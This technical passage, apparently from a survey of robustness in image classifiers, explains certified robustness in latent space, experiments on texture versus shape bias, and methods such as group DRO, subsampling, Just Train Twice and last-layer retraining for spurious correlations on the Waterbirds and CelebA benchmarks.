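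The proof starts from z, after the encoder has done its work. It doesn't show that a real photograph of the same person with a turned head would produce a z inside the certified range. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this connection by changing the brightness of tower images directly. Of 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified for the 25% range, their check classed 96 as open to attack through such changes. They take the low number as evidence that the certificates carry over to real changes, but a proof that covered those changes would have allowed none. (They used a bounding method for the check, and a failure to prove safety isn't proof of an attack, so the true number may be lower.)

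The range on the specification sheet is an average over the training images, widened by a standard deviation, so a new image can fall inside it without being close to any verified image. To get a guarantee for the new image, the user would have to run the verification again on that image's z.

### Certificates for concepts and words

A generator can also have named switches. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used one in which each of 15 numbered concepts describes a visible attribute of a bird and can be on or off. They certified classifiers with randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's answer with a majority vote over many randomly altered versions of the input. Suppose the alterations are Gaussian noise of size σ in latent space, and the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B. The vote then can't change within the distance

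R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is 0.128. A similar result limits how many concepts can flip without changing the vote. The method works for any network, but the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original classifier. It also holds only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimates from samples.

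Zhang and colleagues tested whether classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, and then the label from those concepts, are more robust than ordinary ones. On birds, the concept-based classifier changed its answer more often than the ordinary one at every strength of alteration, though only the difference for five flipped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler data set, both classifiers rarely changed their answers. A changed answer isn't always an error, because the flipped concepts were chosen at random and could include attributes that identify the species. Testing whether a classifier ignores irrelevant features would first require dividing the concepts into relevant and irrelevant ones.

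Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, dispense with the generator. They argue that training one requires enough data for every kind of variation. A vision-language model turns images and texts into lists of numbers in a shared space, called embeddings, and labels an image with the class whose text embedding is most similar. Two texts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a soft photo of gyoza", define a plane in this space. The method splits the image's embedding z into a part in the plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥, then rotates only the part in the plane:

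γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane. The similarity to each class is then a constant plus a multiple of cos φ and a multiple of sin φ. A program can calculate exactly where one class overtakes another, so the method needs no loose bounds. For one image of gyoza, the label stayed "gyoza" over the first 63% of the way towards "soft" and then became "dumplings".

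The certificate is exact for the rotated embedding, but nobody has proved that softening the actual photograph would move its embedding along the same path. Yang and colleagues support this assumption with experiments on generated and real images, in which the rotations matched the intended changes and the certificates matched the changes in the model's answers. The method lets users write a specification as a sentence, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents that sentence's meaning.

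## A cat with elephant skin: texture against shape in photographs

Texture, the repeating pattern of a surface such as fur, bark or brickwork, is a cue that photographs contain and plain coloured digits lack. Many researchers once assumed that networks recognise objects mainly by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

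### Sixteen categories and two cues

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were skin or fur, while those for man-made objects were usually many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

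A style-transfer program then combined object pictures with texture pictures. For each pair, it adjusted an image until a network's activations matched the object's layout and the texture's overall statistics. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, but the analysis excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images.

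Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = (shape answers) / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images and gives the shape's category for 12, the texture's category for 48 and some other category for 40. Its shape bias is 12/(12 + 48) = 20%, because the 40 other answers don't count. A network that guesses at random has a shape bias of about 50%, because it picks both categories equally often.

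People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three answers were "Indian elephant", "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan".

### Repainting the training images

Geirhos and colleagues then used a faster style-transfer program to replace the texture and colours of each photograph in ImageNet with those of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They kept the original labels. In the new data set, Stylized-ImageNet, the pattern on a cat's body no longer indicates that it is a cat.

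Repainting the training photographs specifies an invariance, f(t(x)) = f(x), where t repaints an image in the style of any painting, but this requirement appears only in the training data. Like RandMix, the method chooses the changes at random. It repaints each photograph only once, so the network doesn't train on the same photograph in several styles. The invariance covers more than texture, since repainting also changes colours and can disturb small contours.

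To check that repainting removes texture cues, the study used networks that can only combine evidence from small patches. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones, even after training on repainted images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on repainted images after training on them, and 16.4% after training on photographs alone.

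Training on repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows how its other results changed. The damage score averages the errors over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, so a lower score is better.

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection score | Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
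| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training only on repainted images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 percentage points. This was probably partly because texture carries useful information and partly because paintings differ from photographs. Adding photographs to the training set recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a final round of training on photographs raised it slightly above the ordinary network's.

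### Does shape bias make networks more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the greater robustness to reliance on shape, arguing that rain, snow and noise easily distort local textures while an object's shape stays relatively stable. But the network trained only on repainted images, whose shape bias was 81%, had a slightly worse damage score than the ordinary network. It handled noise better, but zoom blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression much worse. Its accuracy on undamaged photographs was much lower to begin with, so damage reduced it by less. Training on both ordinary and repainted images produced the clear improvement.

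Repainting makes texture useless, which favours shape, but it also makes the training images far more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training some networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines with no texture. They used a ResNet18 and 20 ImageNet classes, and fine-tuned the networks on a mixture of altered images and photographs.

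On 400 cue-conflict images, the network trained on photographs gave 63 shape answers, compared with 144 for the one trained with repainted images and 155 for the one trained with edge maps. Only repainting considerably improved robustness to damaged images, although edge maps should have helped at least as much if shape bias caused robustness. The most robust networks were trained on repainted edge maps blended with the original photographs, even though the blending strongly reduced their shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

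Their result concerns damage such as noise and blur, so it doesn't show that shape bias is useless when the texture itself changes, as in a sketch.

### Data, cropping and architecture

The texture bias seems to contradict the equal-cue experiments, in which Hermann and Lampinen found shape easier to decode than texture. To investigate where the bias comes from, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first trained networks directly on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. These architectures do not prevent networks from learning shape, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned them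 faster.

Hermann and colleagues then looked at the standard way of training networks on ImageNet, which cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes only 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat often contains plenty of fur but no outline. When they used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly distorting colours and adding blur and noise also raised the shape bias. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another.

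| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Also with more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

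The last network gave more shape answers than texture answers without training on any paintings, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 5.5 points lower than the standard network's. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy on sketches came from the first three changes. Raising the shape bias further, from 36.1% to 62.2%, added less than one point, so even on sketches a higher shape bias doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

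Architecture mattered less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the main operation in transformers, changed shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. The training objective also had some effect. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to recognise altered versions of the same image, reached a shape bias of 37.0%. Ordinary training with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective. The network trained with labels and alterations was 76.3% accurate on ImageNet, so a higher shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy.

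Texture-biased networks also contain information about shape. A linear classifier could decode the shape of cue-conflict images from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 77.9% accuracy, and their texture with 65.6%. Mummadi and colleagues considerably increased an ordinary network's shape bias by retraining only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal signals. They conclude that such networks learn shape features but give them little weight.

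### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question the cue-conflict test itself. They make three objections to how it worked:

- The transferred "texture" also contains colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of an outline.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more of the image.
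- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them, using 9 large tiles for overall shape and 36 small ones for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs under these conditions. The people chose from written category names instead of icons.

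The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Classifier | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
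| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when a filter reduced texture, but nearly three quarters when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Better training greatly reduced this reliance without changing the basic architecture.

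The two main alterations differ in strength, however. By the study's measurements, the filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. A larger drop after shuffling may therefore be partly due to a larger change to the image. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues but don't eliminate them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles.

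Researchers also interpret shuffled images in opposite ways. Mummadi and colleagues treat high accuracy on them as a sign of reliance on texture, because texture survives the shuffling. In Burgert and colleagues' study, people kept 76% of their accuracy on shuffled images and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%, so by that standard the people relied more on texture than the network did. More likely, people can recognise an animal from one tile that shows an eye or an ear.

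### How both tests can be right about one network

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, texture contributes 3 points to "cat" and shape contributes 2, while no other category gets more than 1 point. If either cue is removed, "cat" still wins, so suppression tests show that the network doesn't need both. On a cat with elephant skin, however, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The same happens on every such image, so the network's shape bias is 0%.

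The suppression test measures whether the remaining cues are enough for a correct answer, while the conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when they disagree. The conflict test is closer to what an invariance specification requires, because it replaces the texture and checks whether the answer changes with it. A network can keep all its accuracy without texture and still change its answer when the texture is misleading.

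Conflict tests have measurement problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gives 80% shape answers and 20% texture answers has the same shape bias as one that gives 8% and 2%, although the second rarely recognises either. When they reduced the numerical precision of ResNets, accuracy fell but shape bias rose. This may be partly because a badly degraded network approaches random guessing, which has a shape bias of about 50%.

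Many of the original images are also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the original images, agreement was 0.73 on shape and only 0.29 on texture. Kim and colleagues therefore built a new set in which each image presents one cue in a purer form. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

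The new score gives a network 1 point if it ranks the correct category first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Texture's share of ResNet-50's total score was 0.49 on the new set, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the original images. This suggests that the network can use both cues about equally well. The new score doesn't predict how the network would classify a cat with elephant skin, because the new images no longer combine one category's shape with another's texture.

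### Large transformers and image-text models

Newer networks are generally less texture-biased than the CNNs of 2018. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their model matched people's balance of shape and texture more closely than any earlier model. The largest previous vision transformer had 4 billion parameters. Scale and architecture may not fully explain this, since an ordinary vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with modern training had similar results in Burgert and colleagues' tests.

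Models that combine images with text also use shape more. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the original cue-conflict images to models from 2024 or earlier that answer questions about pictures. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 96% for people. CLIP ViT-L/14, which many of the models use to process images, scored about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues note that the only models known to reach human levels of shape bias were classifiers built from image generators.

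More recent studies found similar results using other measures. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Only one had a statistically significant preference for shape on the original images, but all three did on the new images, as did three versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without text. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language guidance to the training of image classifiers shifted their answers markedly from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images made from a reduced version of ImageNet.

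Users of image-text models can try saying in the prompt which feature the model should use. Gavrikov and colleagues changed the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. They used another language model to search for effective prompts on the test images, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a user would get at the first attempt. Even with the best prompt, the model's shape bias was far below that of people. People also find such instructions difficult to follow. When Geirhos and colleagues asked participants to ignore shape and click on the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%.

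### Is texture irrelevant?

Texture is often a strong clue to what an object is. The people in Geirhos and colleagues' study recognised nearly all the pure texture pictures, so they could identify an elephant from its skin alone. Bark can help someone tell apart trees with similar outlines. Hermann and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's many dog breeds, some of which have similar shapes and differ mainly in their coats. A classifier that ignored texture would confuse those breeds.

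Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways and found that those that used both shape and texture well tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. The original cue-conflict images had led to contradictory conclusions. More accurate models tended to prefer texture when the comparison was across training methods, but shape when it was across architectures.

Texture is therefore unlike the colour of a digit, which never affects the correct label. For most photographs, it makes more sense to let the classifier use texture but not let texture override a clear shape. Training on photographs together with repainted copies comes closer to this than training on repainted images alone, because texture still helps the classifier label the photographs. Putting shape first is a human judgement. Nothing in a picture of a cat with elephant skin makes "cat" the correct answer,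 which was acknowledged in the instructions to the participants.

Whether a classifier should ignore texture also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on aerial images and found that reducing texture lowered accuracy substantially on all five data sets, much more than on everyday photographs. Many aerial categories, such as fields and residential areas, have no characteristic outline. Repainting a field in the style of a random painting would keep the label "field" but remove much of the evidence for it.

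## Waterbirds and blond hair: training with group labels

The same cue can be a core feature in one task and a spurious attribute in another, so someone has to state which it is. A digit classifier should ignore colour, but a classifier that detects blond hair needs hair colour and should ignore other attributes, such as the person's sex.

Sagawa and colleagues train image classifiers to ignore irrelevant features by using group labels, which give both the class and the spurious attribute of each training image. They tested this on hair colour in CelebA and on Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird pictures. Many later studies use the same two benchmarks, often to test methods that need fewer group labels.

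### Two benchmarks with rare exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one public collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. They labelled each bird a "waterbird" if it was a seabird or waterfowl, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, and a "landbird" otherwise. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and land backgrounds show a forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background.

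The CelebA task uses unaltered photographs. The label indicates whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is the data set's yes-or-no attribute "male".

| Benchmark | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
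| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The CelebA counts come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and the Waterbirds counts from Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. (Idrissi and colleagues also list the four Waterbirds numbers, but under the wrong group names.)

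A rule based only on the background classifies 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. Sex alone can't identify blond hair in CelebA, because most of the women aren't blond either, but it helps when the hair is hard to judge. About one woman in four is blond, compared with only one man in fifty, so the odds of blond hair are 15 times higher for a woman. A classifier can therefore lower its average loss by labelling men in ambiguous photographs "not blond", and it will then miss many blond men.

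In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure accuracy on. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, so a classifier that relies on the background can still have a high average.

### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a classifier on the group with the highest loss. It would not stop a classifier from using colour in Coloured MNIST, but in Waterbirds a classifier that uses only the background misclassifies every image in two of the four groups.

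Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g for a network with parameters θ. The largest of these losses changes abruptly from one group to another during training, which can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1, and solve

minimise over θ the maximum over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

The weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the problem is unchanged. The algorithm alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and training the network on the weighted loss.

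The slope of the weighted sum with respect to q_g is simply L_g. Exponentiated gradient ascent multiplies each weight by e raised to a small multiple η of its slope, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

q_g ← q_g e^(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h e^(ηL_h).

The network then takes an ordinary training step, in which each group counts in proportion to its weight:

θ ← θ − η_θ Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(θ),

where η_θ is the size of the step. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses and slopes from small batches of images.

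Suppose all four weights start at 25% and η is 0.1, the value that Idrissi and colleagues use. If waterbirds on land have a loss of 1.6, the update multiplies their weight by e^0.16 ≈ 1.174, giving 0.293. The four new weights add up to 1.074, so rescaling gives 0.293/1.074 = 27.3%. The table shows the weights for all four groups and how they would change if the losses stayed the same.

| Group | Loss | Share of training images | Weight after 1 update | After 10 updates | After 50 updates |
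|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 73.0% | 23.5% | 11.5% | 0.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 3.8% | 25.2% | 23.1% | 1.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 22.0% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 0.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.6 | 1.2% | 27.3% | 51.4% | 98.0% |

With these losses, ERM would minimise an average loss of 0.19, of which waterbirds on land contribute only 0.02. Group DRO soon trains almost entirely on that group. In a real run, the group's loss then falls, and once another group has a higher loss, that other group's weight starts to rise.

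Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps when the loss is convex, so that it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. The method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

Fixed group weights can't always replace group DRO, although they would be simpler. Suppose training can produce only three networks. The first has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO chooses the third because its worst loss is the lowest. No fixed weighting does, because one of the other two networks always has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less, which is below 0.6. For convex losses, some fixed weighting always gives the same solution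 as group DRO, but finding it is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

### Why large networks need strong regularisation

Group DRO on its own did little to improve large networks. With the usual settings, a ResNet-50 classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups. The average loss and the worst-group loss were both close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing to correct. The network had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

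Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, either by adding a large penalty on the squares of the parameters or by ending training after a single pass through the data. The penalty was 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
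|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong parameter penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopping after one pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ERM worse on the rare groups. When a network can't fit every image, one trained with ERM is least accurate on the groups that contribute least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

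Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training then continues to focus on the smaller group even after its measured loss falls below the larger group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

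For each method, the final comparison used the regularisation that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. It also included a method that draws training images from all groups equally often.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
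| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA. Some loss is to be expected, because the background and the person's sex help predict the label on data like the training set.

Group DRO can help even when the groups aren't exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes unrelated to the problem, such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups instead of four. Group DRO trained with these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

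### Balancing the groups

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether such an elaborate method is necessary. One of their alternatives, subsampling, discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, so that the attribute no longer predicts the label. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Another, reweighting, keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often.

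They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | Group labels for training images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| Reweighting by label only | No | 86.1% ± 0.7 | 82.9% ± 2.2 |
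| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6% ± 1.6 | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

The methods that use group labels for training did not differ significantly on either benchmark, but subsampling was much faster. Over these two benchmarks and two text benchmarks, a pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO.

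In Idrissi and colleagues' study, ERM scored 22 and 32 points higher than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, although both studies chose settings by worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues tried more settings, including the number of images per training step, which probably explains much of the difference. A new method can therefore look much better than ERM partly because the ERM network it is compared with was trained with poor settings.

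Subsampling and reweighting both balance the groups, but subsampling depends much less on strong regularisation. Without it, average worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling. The behaviour of linear classifiers may explain the difference. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, long training moves it as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Giving those examples more weight doesn't change the boundary, but removing some of them can.

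Reaching 89.1% with 224 images also raises doubts about the benchmark. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining images.

### Learning from a first network's mistakes

Labelling the groups in a large training set is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a network's mistakes to find images that probably contradict the spurious correlation. Their method, Just Train Twice (JTT), has three steps:

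1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on the full training set, with each collected image repeated many times.

The first network must stop training early, because once it fits every training image, it makes no mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes, and worse with fewer or more.

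In Liu and colleagues' experiments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely over settings and found no such advantage over ERM. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on Waterbirds, almost the same as ERM's, and 75.6% on CelebA, below ERM's 79.7%.

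The collected images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But by Liu and colleagues' figures, these made up only about a fifth of the collection, while more than half were waterbirds on water, which fit the correlation. The first network often misclassifies waterbirds because they are rare on any background. Removing the waterbirds on water from the collection lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so repeating those images helps too.

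When Liu and colleagues replaced every image JTT had collected with a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed, at 86%. JTT therefore doesn't depend on finding particularly informative images, and seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups.

JTT still needs group labels for validation images, which are used to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the images it misclassifies. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than for ERM with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. But the validation set can be small. With 119 labelled images, a tenth of the original set, JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, though halving that number reduced the result to 76.0%.

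Other methods have the same problem. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy across their four benchmarks fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a network than for training it.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on the background may have failed to learn what birds look like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found strong evidence for the second explanation on Waterbirds. They trained networks with ERM on versions of the data with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on the usual pasted backgrounds and on plain grey ones.

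| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, pasted backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched birds recognised birds well when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a gull adds 2 points for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the network classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird, but the same gull on a grey background as a waterbird.

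This suggests a cheap remedy, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network on all the training images with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer, which converts the representation into scores for the labels.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the validation set, repeated the last step with ten random selections and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% for the original networks. Average accuracy was 94.2% and 91.3%. The balanced images should be new to the network, because reusing training images for the last step gave worse results.

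The networks had already trained on ImageNet, so what they had learned about birds may not have come from Waterbirds. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could identify the harder image almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always predicted the label, a new last layer still worked for harder digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks. A network can therefore learn a core feature that it hardly uses, but it may not learn a much harder feature well if a very simple one always predicts the label.

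A new last layer can only use features the earlier layers have already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those photographs gives a shape bias of 81%.

They also reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious attribute. The results were similar. The same representation can work for either task, and the labels on the balanced images determine which cue the last layer uses.

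All these methods use group labels somewhere, as the table shows.

| Method | Use of group labels in the training set | Use of group labels in the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, as Idrissi and colleagues ran it | None | Choosing settings |
| Just Train Twice | None | Choosing settings |
| Subsampling or reweighting by group | Balancing the groups | Choosing settings |
| Group DRO | Calculating each group's loss | Choosing settings |
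| Last-layer retraining | None | Training the last layer and choosing its one setting |

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has labelled validation images should use them to improve the network as well as to choose its settings.

### When every training image fits the correlation

These methods can do little if every training image fits the correlation, because there are then only two groups, and a classifier that uses only the background classifies both perfectly. Roder and Schweighofer tested this case by removing the 240 images of birds on mismatched backgrounds from the training set.

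Their own method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing combinations by swapping backgrounds. A small network learns to separate the bird from its surroundings, using 287 images in which people have marked the patches that contain the bird. A second network fills the hole the bird leaves in the background. The program then moves, resizes or rotates the birds, pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds, and trains the classifier on the new images.

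The method works without information about which backgrounds show water. It picks one of the two bird labels at random, then picks a background from an image with that label. Because the labels and backgrounds are so strongly correlated, this produces land and water about equally often. The filled-in backgrounds don't need to look good, since scrambling the pixels in the hole often worked well too.

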